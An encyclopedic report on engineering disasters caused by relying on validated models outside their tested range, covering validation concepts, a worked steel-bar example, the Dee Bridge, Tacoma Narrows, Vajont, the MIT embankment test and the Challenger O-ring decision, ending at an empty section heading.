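# Engineering disasters caused by validated models used outside their domain of validity

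## What it means to validate a model, and where validity ends

An engineering model is a formula, computer program or physical test rig that engineers use to predict how a real system will behave. Engineers validate a model by comparing its predictions with measurements, which tests it only under the conditions they measured. A bridge, aircraft or oil platform may later meet other conditions. If designers or managers still rely on the model then, its earlier agreement with measurements is much weaker evidence of its accuracy than they may think. Several disasters since the mid-nineteenth century happened after people relied on a model in this way.

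Engineers use models because the alternative is often to build the thing and see whether it breaks. Sometimes even that is impossible. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a survey published by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the example of a nuclear plant's containment building failing at full scale. Someone has to decide whether the building is strong enough without running that experiment.

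### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers divide what people outside the field tend to call "checking" a model into verification, calibration and validation.

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. The analyst compares the program's output with exact solutions, where these exist, and looks for the usual sources of error: a mesh or time step that is too coarse, iterations that stopped too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. These checks do not involve any comparison with the real world, so a program can pass them all even if its equations do not describe any real system.

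Calibration means adjusting a model's constants until its output matches test data. It is a normal part of building a model, but a good match is weak evidence of accuracy because the analyst adjusted the model to produce it. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) point out in *Validation* that calibration produces a changed model, whose accuracy still has to be assessed against new data.

Validation means comparing a model's predictions with measurements of the real thing. Roy and Oberkampf recommend doing it blind, with the experimenters giving the modellers the test conditions but withholding the results. Verification should come first, because two errors can cancel each other and make a faulty program look accurate.

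Specialists disagree about what "validated" should mean. Some use it to mean that a model is good enough for its application. Oberkampf and colleagues use it only for the comparison of a model's predictions with measurements, and treat whether the model is good enough as a separate decision. The narrower use is safer here because calling a model "validated" then doesn't imply that it is good enough. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) similarly concludes that simply declaring a model "validated" cannot be justified. A proper statement specifies which quantity the model predicts, how accurately, and over what range of conditions.

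### The domain of validity

A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions over which somebody has shown that it predicts well enough for a stated purpose. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), uses a model of city traffic as its example. A planner deciding whether to build a road should compare the model with rush-hour traffic counts, because a good match on a quiet Sunday morning is little evidence that the model is accurate enough for that decision.

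In an example from the National Research Council, experimenters time the falls of a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball dropped from heights of 10 to 60 metres. They use the results to calibrate a model's constants for gravity and air resistance, then want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. If they need the answer only to within two seconds, a rough, uncalibrated version of the model may be enough. If they need more precision, they have to decide which balls and heights the experiments validate the model for. Strictly, the domain of validity contains only those three balls dropped from those heights. A broader definition includes any ball whose size and density lie between those of the three.

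Predicting inside the range of the tests is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. The boundary is harder to draw when a model has several inputs. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) describes a common convention, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses every test point. The paper treats staying inside the hull as necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, the softball's size and density are well within the range of the other balls, but air resistance also depends on smoothness, and the model has no input for that. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as a region of the model's inputs, which is practical because an analyst can list them. But that region doesn't account for anything the modeller left out, so the National Research Council asks that a description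 of the domain include both the conditions the model takes into account and those it ignores.

A model can be valid within a domain without being strictly true. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, as *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) notes, but engineers get valid predictions from it every day because its errors do not significantly affect the answers they want.

### An invented example: the bar

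The following case is invented, with round numbers typical of mild steel. An engineer hangs weights from a steel bar two metres long, with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres. Under a load of 5 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of half a tonne, the bar stretches by 0.5 mm, and under 10 kN by 1.0 mm. She calibrates a model to these two results:

stretch in millimetres = 0.1 × load in kilonewtons

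To validate the model, she predicts the stretch at 15 and 20 kN before she hangs the weights. Her predictions of 1.5 and 2.0 mm agree with the measurements to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. A colleague verifies the spreadsheet, and neither of them has made a mistake. For predicting stretch to within a few per cent under a steady load, the model's domain of validity is 5 to 20 kN.

The model predicts that the bar will stretch by 3.0 mm at 30 kN. But steel yields above a certain stress, which means it deforms permanently and stretches far more for each added newton. This bar yields at 25 kN, so at 30 kN it stretches by about 60 mm.

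The prediction is wrong by a factor of twenty. A thousand more tests at or below 20 kN would not have revealed the error, because they would have fitted the straight line just as well, and they would have made the engineer more confident in the model. Measuring the constant to another decimal place would not have helped either. One test at a higher load would have helped, as would knowing from another source that steel yields.

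Suppose the question had been about 22 kN instead. The model predicts 2.2 mm, which is correct, although 22 kN is also outside the tested range. To the engineer, 22 and 26 kN look much the same, and if the first few predictions beyond the tests prove correct, she has some reason, though not a very good one, to trust the next.

### Safety factors and the word "conservative"

Engineers normally make a bar stronger than its expected load requires. If a bar has to carry 10 kN in service and the engineer makes it strong enough for 20 kN, she has applied a safety factor of 2. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as ways of drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete data. It classes them as methods for reaching a decision rather than criteria for which decision is right.

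The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the explicit use of safety factors to the 1860s and lists what they are meant to cover: heavier loads and worse materials than the designer foresaw, an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Tests can measure how loads and materials vary, but there is no such data for an unknown mechanism, so a factor meant to cover one is partly a guess.

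A safety factor also protects only against the kind of failure the engineer calculated it for. According to the same entry, a part may need one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading. Suppose the bar has a weld in it, and the 10 kN load is applied and removed a million times. A crack can start at the weld and grow until the bar breaks at half the load it withstood in the tests, even though it still has a factor of 2 against yielding.

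Engineers call a model conservative if its errors fall on the safe side. Suppose the engineer rounds her constant up from 0.1 to 0.12. The model now overstates the stretch by a fifth in every test, so she can fairly call it conservative. But at 30 kN, outside the tested range, it gives 3.6 mm when the real stretch is 60 mm. Tests can show that a model is conservative only over the range they cover, just as they can for accuracy. This limit matters for Crater, the formula behind the estimates of debris damage to the space shuttle Columbia's heat tiles. Knowing that a model is conservative also doesn't establish how safe a structure is. According to a paper from NLR, the Netherlands aerospace centre, the usual calculations of crack growth in aircraft, with their stacked factors, generally give overly conservative lifetimes, while the actual probability of failure remains unknown.

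### Four ways of leaving the domain

The most obvious way to leave the domain is to use an input larger or smaller than any in the tests, such as the 30 kN load. Users of the model can spot this by comparing two numbers, if they know the tested range.

A model can also fail when a mechanism that did not matter in the tests becomes decisive. Fatigue in the welded bar is an example, and it occurs at a load of 10 kN, in the middle of the tested range. The National Research Council warns that a model may lack some piece of physics that was unimportant during calibration and validation but matters a great deal in the new case. It illustrates this with a model of falling balls that includes only gravity and a correction proportional to the height of the drop. The corrected model fits the drops well. But a ball that falls for long enough reaches a constant speed, which the model never predicts,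 so its predictions become suspect as the drops get higher. A larger input often brings in a new mechanism, as it does when the bar yields.

Engineers can also apply a numerical method or a formula to a shape or a load for which nobody has checked its accuracy. The engineer's formula assumes a plain bar. If the bar has a small hole through it, the stress at the edge of the hole is about three times the average, and the metal there starts to yield at about a third of the load that would make a plain bar yield. Finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves for the forces in all of them together, can calculate this stress accurately if the pieces around the hole are small enough. If they are too large, even a program that has been very accurate on plain shapes may be inaccurate there. The solution can be wrong even when the equations are right, as the case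 of the Sleipner A oil platform will show.

Finally, engineers can apply evidence gathered on one version of a product to another, as when a supplier changes the steel and the old test results stay in the file. This can be deliberate and sensible. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers a simulation of the metal plates that surgeons use on ribs. The simulation's makers validated it on bench tests of an existing plate, then use it as the only evidence about a modified one. The study follows a standard method in which the credibility a model needs depends on how much the decision relies on it and on what happens if the decision is wrong. That seems the right way to treat a small design change, but someone has to notice the change and judge whether it is small.

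### Why engineers extrapolate anyway

Engineers cannot avoid sometimes using models outside the conditions in which they were tested. Roy and Oberkampf note that experiments over the whole range of inputs are generally too expensive, or impossible. In medicine, Pathmanathan, Gray, Romero and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, note that there are ethical obstacles as well as financial and technical ones. Sometimes the model must instead predict an output that tests cannot measure. *In silico trials*, a review of models that regulators use to judge medical products, explains that a bench test can measure only some aspects of how a device performs, and that the quantity that matters may lie inside a living body where nobody can measure it.

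Oberkampf and colleagues classify engineering applications by how much of a model's intended use its validation tests cover. They write that the tests cover it completely in the vast majority of modern design. Coverage is partial for the crash behaviour of a new car structure or for a probe entering another planet's atmosphere. For many high-consequence systems there is no coverage, because nobody can run experiments under conditions close to the real ones. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate furthest in some of the cases where failure would do the most harm.

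Analysts can still make a prediction outside the tested range and widen its error band to account for the distance from the tests. Roy and Oberkampf show one way to do this for a rocket nozzle, using made-up measurements. They compare the model's thrust with experiments at pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals and find a mismatch that grows unevenly from 23.0 to 28.8 newtons. A straight line fitted to the mismatches gives 35.6 newtons at 6 megapascals, the pressure of interest. They add 9.7 newtons for the scatter and attach an uncertainty of 45.3 newtons to the prediction.

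This is much better than quoting the error from the tests as if it applied everywhere, but it fails completely on the steel bar. There the mismatch was a few hundredths of a millimetre at every load, with no trend, so the same procedure would predict a tiny error at 30 kN, where the true error is 57 mm. The method assumes that the model goes wrong gradually. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore want models used far beyond their tests to get the right answers for the right reasons, and they do not regard calibration as a convincing starting point. An engineer can learn that the straight line has an end by understanding why steel stretches, but not by fitting the line more closely.

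One can also extend a model beyond its validated range in small steps, checking each one. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) does this with models trained on a limited range. Each model predicts the next point outside the range, and if the prediction passes a check, the point is added to the model's history before the next step. The check is possible because the problem, a classic one in diffusion, has an exact solution. According to the paper, data outside the range are rarely available in engineering practice.

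There is no general measure of when a new case is too far from the tested ones for a model to be trusted. Oberkampf and colleagues ask how anyone would determine how close the cases are when the space containing them is so poorly defined, and the National Research Council lists a rigorous definition of that closeness as an unsolved problem. Decisions therefore depend on the judgement of people who know the physics, and on whether they tell decision-makers when a prediction is for conditions outside those tested.

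### Which disasters count

A disaster belongs in this report if it meets three criteria. Tests or a record of successful use had given people reason to trust the model under some conditions. Someone then relied on it for a decision under different conditions. Investigators linked the loss to that reliance. Collapses caused by arithmetic errors do not qualify, nor do those where the designers had no tested model.

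Few of these disasters result only from using a model outside its domain of validity. Construction, budgets, deadlines and inspection are usually involved as well, and investigators tend to name several causes without saying how much each contributed. The limit of the domain may also have been invisible at the time, even if it is easy to identify after the failure. A fair reading of any case has to ask what the people involved could have known beforehand.

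## Bridges, a dam and a test embankment, 1847 to 1975

### The Dee Bridge, 1847

In 1846 the Chester and Holyhead Railway built a bridge over the River Dee at Chester, England, under its chief engineer, Robert Stephenson. The bridge had three 98-foot spans, and each track ran between a pair of cast-iron girders. Foundries rarely cast beams much longer than 30 feet, so each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end and strengthened with wrought-iron bars fixed along it.

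Cast iron resists squeezing far better than stretching. When a train bends a girder it squeezes the top and stretches the bottom, so the bottom normally breaks first. Around 1830 the English experimenter Eaton Hodgkinson broke a long series of iron beams, most of them only a few feet long. He found that the best shape had a bottom flange, the flat plate along the lower edge, with about six times the area of the top one. He also gave a rule for the load at mid-span that breaks such a beam:

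breaking load in tons = 26 × area of bottom flange × depth ÷ span

with every dimension in inches. The Dee girders, which followed his general recommendations according to Grace's Guide, were 45 inches deep and had bottom flanges of 60 square inches. Over 98 feet the rule gives about 60 tons, or 120 tons if the load is spread evenly along the girder. Velez (2013), in *Design Complacency*, a student case study of the collapse, puts the safety factor of the cast iron alone at about 1.5. Stephenson counted on the wrought-iron bars to raise it to an acceptable level, though he could not calculate precisely by how much.

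He had reason to trust the design. He had built iron bridges successfully for more than a decade, and three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed safely at the opening. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely about failures, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked this type of girder but more or less admitted passing the bridge because others like it seemed to be working. But the Dee spans were nearly ten feet longer than any earlier ones of the type.

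Hodgkinson's rule has no term for the top flange. This omission is harmless in a short beam, but in a long one the compressed top flange can bow sideways and twist the whole beam, a failure called lateral torsional buckling. For a given cross-section, the bending that snaps the bottom flange is the same at any length, but the bending that causes buckling roughly halves when the length doubles, so beyond some length the beam buckles first. Two features of the Dee design made buckling more likely. The track timbers rested on one side of each girder's lower flange, which twisted the girder, and the wrought-iron bars added to the compression in the top. The foundry had tested the girders with the load placed evenly on both sides.

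On 24 May 1847, after six trains had crossed, workers spread about 18 tons of stone over the timbers to protect them from fire. The next train broke a girder, and five people died.

Engineers still disagree about how the girder failed. One explanation is buckling, but the National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester* argues that this doesn't explain the brittle cracking, and that a fatigue crack more likely grew from a sharp corner in the lower flange as trains flexed the girder. Hodgkinson's rule covers neither mechanism, because he derived it by loading short beams once until they broke.

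There had been warnings. One casting cracked before the bridge was finished, and Stephenson blamed a foundry defect and replaced it. Painters working under the bridge measured it sinking three to five inches under passenger trains, though the girders had sunk no more than two and a half inches in the foundry's tests. Stephenson apparently did not know of the painters' measurements, but the engineer William Fairbairn had warned him about cast-iron girders a few months before construction began. Petroski (2007) reports that the inquest jury feared about a hundred similar bridges were unsafe.

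### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Early designers of suspension bridges gave them stiff decks, partly because they assumed that the cable kept its shape when a train came onto the bridge. On that assumption the deck has to be strong enough to spread the load along the cable. In 1888 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a more accurate account, the deflection theory, which allows for the cable's change of shape. The weight of the bridge keeps the cable very taut, and a taut cable resists being pushed out of line. Melan's equation for the deck is

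EI v⁗ − (H + h) v″ = p − (w/H) h

where v is how far the deck sinks at each point, EI its bending stiffness, w the bridge's own weight per foot, H the horizontal pull in the cables due to that weight, p the traffic load and h the extra pull the traffic adds. The primes denote rates of change along the deck. If H is large, the second term can carry almost all of the traffic load and the deck's own stiffness hardly matters. For a cable whose sag is a twelfth of its span, H is one and a half times the weight of the whole span. Designers concluded that a long, heavy bridge needed very little stiffness in its deck.

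For slow, heavy loads this was correct, and engineers still use the theory. Leon Moisseiff, a New York designer, applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and over the next thirty years a series of successful bridges confirmed it. In 1933 he and Frederick Lienhard extended it to wind from the side. As the wind pushes the deck sideways, the cables swing with it and carry part of the load to the towers, so decks could be narrower too.

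Moisseiff's bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, had a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had proposed stiffening it with trusses 25 feet deep, but Moisseiff used solid plate girders 8 feet deep instead. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Tacoma's ratio of length to width was 72, more than twice as large, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000. With cables of the same span and sag, a deck a fifth as heavy produces a fifth of the pull H. The new bridge lacked most of the weight that had kept earlier ones steady.

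The bridge still passed the static calculation. Published figures for its sideways design wind load range from 30 to 50 pounds per square foot, equivalent to a steady wind of well over 100 miles an hour. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of 42 miles an hour destroyed it. Wind pressure grows with the square of speed, and at 42 miles an hour it is about 4.5 pounds per square foot, between a seventh and an eleventh of the design load.

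What brought it down was a motion that fed itself. The deck had been moving in vertical waves that morning when a clamp on one of the cables slipped, and it began to twist from side to side about a dozen times a minute. As a blunt deck twists, the air flowing past it changes, and at Tacoma the change pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. In simplified form:

I θ″ + c θ′ + k θ = A θ′

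Here θ is the angle of twist, and the primes now denote rates of change in time. I is the deck's inertia, c its damping (the friction that makes a swing die away), k its stiffness against twisting, and A the strength of the wind's push, which grows with wind speed. Moving A to the left leaves a net damping of c − A. If the wind is strong enough for A to exceed c, each swing is larger than the last, even without gusts that match the deck's rhythm. At the wind speed during the collapse, swirls of air coming off the deck would have formed about once a second, while the deck was twisting once every five seconds. This mismatch counts against the common popular explanation that the deck collapsed because of resonance with the swirls.

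A static theory gives the position where the deck comes to rest under a steady wind load. A deck at rest has zero angular velocity (θ′), so the term for the effect that destroyed the bridge is zero for any wind load.

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied suspension bridges wrecked by wind and added stays and stiffening trusses to his own. These worked so well that, by Brady's account, later designers came to think failure from wind very unlikely and gradually left out the stays and trusses. By the late 1930s several slender new bridges were moving in the wind, and engineers were adding cables to steady them without agreeing where the cables should go. The official investigation concluded that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of his day. That seems fair, but by then there was evidence against that practice. Aircraft engineers also had a theory of wing flutter,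 a closely related motion, but bridge designers were not using it.

### Vajont, 1963

The electricity company SADE built a 262-metre-high arch dam at Vajont, in the Italian Alps. In November 1960, while SADE was first filling the reservoir, 700,000 cubic metres of rock fell into it from Monte Toc, and a crack about two kilometres long opened across the mountainside. Worried about a larger slide, SADE asked Augusto Ghetti, a hydraulics professor at Padua, to test what wave it would cause.

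Ghetti built a 1:200 scale model of the reservoir. Hydraulic engineers had long used such models successfully for waves and spillways, and the scaling is well understood. If lengths shrink by a factor of 200, times and speeds must shrink by the square root of 200, about 14, for waves to behave the same way, so a minute at Vajont becomes about four seconds in the model. Volumes shrink by a factor of eight million, so Ghetti used five cubic metres of gravel to represent a slide of 40 million cubic metres. For the worst case he assumed a fall lasting about a minute, and he released the two halves of the slope separately because the company expected the mountainside to come down in parts.

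In 1962 he reported that a reservoir level of 700 metres above the sea, some 25 metres below the top of the dam, would be absolutely safe even against the most catastrophic slide that could be foreseen. The model was good evidence about how water responds to a given slide, but his conclusion also depended on the slide he assumed. Leopold Müller, an Austrian rock engineer advising the company, had estimated the unstable mass at about 200 million cubic metres in 1961, before the tests ended.

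The company had a second reason for confidence. When the slope crept faster in 1960, engineers lowered the reservoir and the creep nearly stopped. The same thing happened in the winter of 1962 to 1963. In September 1963, with the reservoir at about 710 metres and the slope moving again, they began to lower the water a third time, towards the level that Ghetti had called safe. But the slope sped up, to around 20 centimetres a day.

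On the night of 9 October the reservoir stood at almost exactly 700 metres. About 270 million cubic metres of rock came down together, nearly seven times the volume in the model, at roughly 20 to 30 metres per second. Gravel spreads out as it moves and lets water in between the stones, but the rock of Monte Toc stayed in one piece and pushed the water ahead of it. The wave climbed more than 200 metres up the opposite side of the valley and poured over the dam, which survived, killing about 2,000 people, most of them in the town of Longarone below.

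The scale model influenced what people believed they could safely do, but it did not cause the slide, which would have been a disaster at many reservoir levels. The authorities evacuated the slopes of Monte Toc but not Longarone. A test scaled to the volume and speed of the real slide would have needed about 34 cubic metres of material, which the laboratory could easily have handled, but someone would first have had to decide that such a slide was possible.

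### Did bridges fail every thirty years?

Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, compared large bridge failures in his 1977 thesis. In a paper that year, he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, pointed out that the failures had occurred about thirty years apart. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents, and that the pattern concerns cases where a weakness appeared in a well-established type of bridge.

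| Year | Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron girder | Sideways buckling of the girders (disputed) |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, USA | Suspension | Motion driven by the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with small flaws and welding stresses |

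Sibly and Walker argue that a factor that hardly matters in the early examples of a type becomes decisive as the bridges grow. They also argue that designers forget what their methods were based on and where they stop being valid. Thirty years might be roughly how long it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the reasoning of the last.

The technical part fits the Dee and Tacoma well. It fits the Tay Bridge less well, since none of that bridge's spans was longer than others of the time, and the president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained. The idea about generations is weaker. Tacoma supports it, to the extent that designers had let Roebling's precautions lapse. But at the Dee, Stephenson was extending his own methods, so there was no earlier generation's reasoning to lose.

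The five dates are separated by intervals of 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. Such even spacing would be very unlikely if failures came at random, but it doesn't show that something was driving them, because Sibly and Walker chose a handful of cases from 143 accidents. A different view of which failures were major would have given different dates. They offered the timing as a point for discussion, not as a serious finding.

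Petroski tested the pattern by making a forecast. In the early 1990s he suggested that a major failure might come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose cables run straight from the towers to the deck. None collapsed. In American Scientist he instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed soon after opening because they swayed under walkers. Both are good examples of a neglected load becoming important, but neither collapsed. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range". According to Brady, he later excluded that collapse because it was caused by undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour. A forecast is hard to prove wrong if it can be stretched to cover a miss of seven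 years, a different type of bridge and a failure without a collapse. The next date in the series is 2030.

### The test embankment, 1974

None of the engineers at Chester, Tacoma or Vajont left a numerical statement of how sure they were. In 1974 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an experiment in which engineers had to give one. A 40-foot highway embankment had stood on 120 feet of soft clay north of Boston since 1968. *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, a report from the project, describes how MIT and the state's public works department planned to load one stretch to complete failure to test methods for predicting stability.

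Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, describes the outcome, drawing on a paper by Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke (1976). The organisers invited seven acknowledged experts to predict how much extra fill would make the embankment fail. Each gave a best estimate and a range that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. The embankment failed under 18.7 feet of extra fill.

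As a group the experts predicted the failure height well. Their best estimates averaged 15.6 feet of added height, and since failure depends on the total height, that amounts to predicting collapse at 55.6 feet when it came at 58.7, an error of about 5 per cent. None of their seven 50 per cent ranges contained the true figure of 18.7 feet, though three or four should have if the ranges were well calibrated. The true figure lay between the experts' minimum and maximum values in only three cases out of seven, and some of these outer ranges were no wider than the same expert's 50 per cent range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that engineers mean very different things by "minimum" and "maximum", and that the words are useless without a probability attached.

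Members of the audience also made predictions, and 16 of the 26 who took part (62 per cent) gave 50 per cent ranges that contained the right answer, not far from the expected half. They had much less time than the experts, and Christian says it is not clear why they did better. They may have left more room for error because they knew they were guessing, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

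Sources disagree about what the experts' ranges meant. A slide of the same results in Texas A&M's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), from a talk by the engineer Gregory Baecher, labels them as 95 per cent bounds. Christian's account is more detailed and probably right. If the slide is right, the experts were overconfident by much more than his account suggests.

The result agrees with a wider finding, which Christian also reports, that experts tend to estimate averages well but understate their uncertainty. On its own, it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the seven predictions were not independent. The experts were all predicting the same event in the same clay, probably with similar methods, so anything unusual about the site would have pushed them all wrong together. If the ranges had been independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, all seven would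 miss only once in 128 trials. In the extreme case, the seven misses count as one, and a 50 per cent range misses half the time. Measuring whether an engineer is overconfident requires comparing many of his predictions, about different sites, with what happened. Baecher's talk includes a chart of such comparisons for 65 of his own forecasts.

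## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for four years that hot gas was damaging the seals in these joints. They had a model that predicted how deep the damage could go, and a record of 24 flights without a loss. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because the joints would be far colder than on any of those flights.

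### The joint and its seals

Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from four steel segments, so a shuttle had six "field joints", three on each booster. At each joint, the rim of one segment fit into a U-shaped channel on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty on the inside kept the flame away from the rubber. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

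*An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), a chapter of the Presidential Commission's official report on the Challenger accident, traces the joint problem to a 1977 test. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure in a firing motor would squeeze the joint tighter, but when its engineers filled a case with water at one and a half times that pressure, the joint opened. Because the gap widened for about 0.6 seconds after ignition, the compressed O-ring had to spring back, or the gas had to push it into place, before the gap got too wide. In 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second O-ring as a dependable backup, though many managers continued to treat it as one.

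Hot gas damaged the rings in two ways. In erosion, a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and burned away part of a ring that had already sealed. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it had sealed and left soot in the grease behind it. Blow-by was more dangerous because the ring burned while it was still sealing. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that a ring lost material much faster in that state. The designers had expected neither. The first erosion appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when one ring lost 0.053 inches.

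### The erosion model

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote an appendix to its report. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how the analysts calculated erosion. They assumed that a stream of hot gas struck the ring, and worked out the heat at the point of impact from reasonable physical laws. For the step from heat to lost rubber they had no theory. They plotted data for a similar material on logarithmic scales, saw something like a straight line, and took its slope:

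depth of erosion = constant × (heat)^0.58

Under this formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by about half. The analysts then calibrated the model by adjusting other numbers until the results agreed with the erosion they had seen, which went about a third of the way to the centre of the ring. Nobody had tested the model against deeper erosion. Feynman objected less to the curve fitting than to trusting its result: "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The data points used to derive the curve ranged from half to twice its values, so for that reason alone real erosion could easily be double the prediction. The strength of the gas stream was also unpredictable because it depended on the holes in the putty.

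Managers nevertheless used the model to approve flights. In 1984 it predicted a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was therefore about 5 per cent, while the data varied by a factor of two. The analysts described the 0.090 figure as conservative, and they may have allowed for some of this scatter. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

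Before Challenger's flight, officials also argued that the rings had a safety factor of three, because erosion on a January 1985 flight had reached a third of the radius and a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman answered that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The rings were not designed to erode either. Nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

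On a flight in April 1985, erosion exceeded the model's limit of 0.090 inches. One primary ring, in the joint between a booster and its nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the ring behind it eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explained that the limit held only if the primary ring sealed. His explanation was physically reasonable, but it put blow-by, the kind of damage most likely to destroy a shuttle, outside the model's domain of validity. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints. He replied that the fault lay in the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings. At the pressure used on the nozzle joint, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, and the field joints already had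 a stronger check.

The higher-pressure leak check blew holes in the putty, which let in the jets of hot gas that eroded the O-rings. The Commission found field-joint damage on 14 per cent of flights at the lowest check pressure and 56 per cent at the highest.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to lose the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure in the three main engines alone at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000.

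The engineers did not all agree, and the estimates from the manufacturer's engineers were closer to management's than to the consultant's. An outside check came from the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crews.

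The 24 successful flights before the accident could not show that the risk was below 1 in 100 per flight, because at that risk a run of 24 successes would still happen nearly four times in five. The damaged seals on some of those flights were evidence of danger, so Feynman objected to treating a safe return as proof that the damage was acceptable. His own estimate of the risk was on the order of 1 per cent. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

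### The cold morning

Engineers calculated the temperature of the joints from the weather with a thermal model instead of measuring it, as the Commission's *Supporting Charts and Documents Referred to During The Commission Investigation and Report* explains. On the 24 earlier flights, the joints had been between 53 and 81°F (12 to 27°C) at launch. The coldest of these flights, in January 1985, had the worst blow-by yet seen in a field joint.

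On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a low of around 20°F overnight and 26°F at the planned launch time. The launch was delayed by two hours, and the air had warmed to 36°F (2°C) when the shuttle lifted off. The coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F, give or take 5 degrees, while the sunlit side of the same booster was about 50°F.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers joined a conference call with NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reproduces much of the testimony about it. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature in 1985 by squeezing rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal.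 At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The company recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its experience.

The evidence was mixed. The plate test had no gas pressure to push the ring into place, and it must have exaggerated the danger, since most flights at around 75°F had no trouble in the field joints. Motors fired on the ground on days as cold as 40°F had shown no field-joint damage. Two rings had sealed at 30°F in a laboratory rig, though the rig did not reproduce the joint. Someone on the call pointed out that there had been blow-by on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the flight at 53°F had left much more soot, and that it was blacker. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

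Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, and Mulloy also disagreed about which temperature mattered. McDonald believed that the motor was qualified only from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy said that this range referred to the average temperature of the propellant. On the morning of the launch that average was 57°F, within the limits, while part of the joint was below freezing. McDonald had told Mulloy that several hours at 100 below zero would hardly change the average, because the propellant insulates itself so well. Checking the average against the range therefore could not show how cold the joint was.

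### The flights without damage

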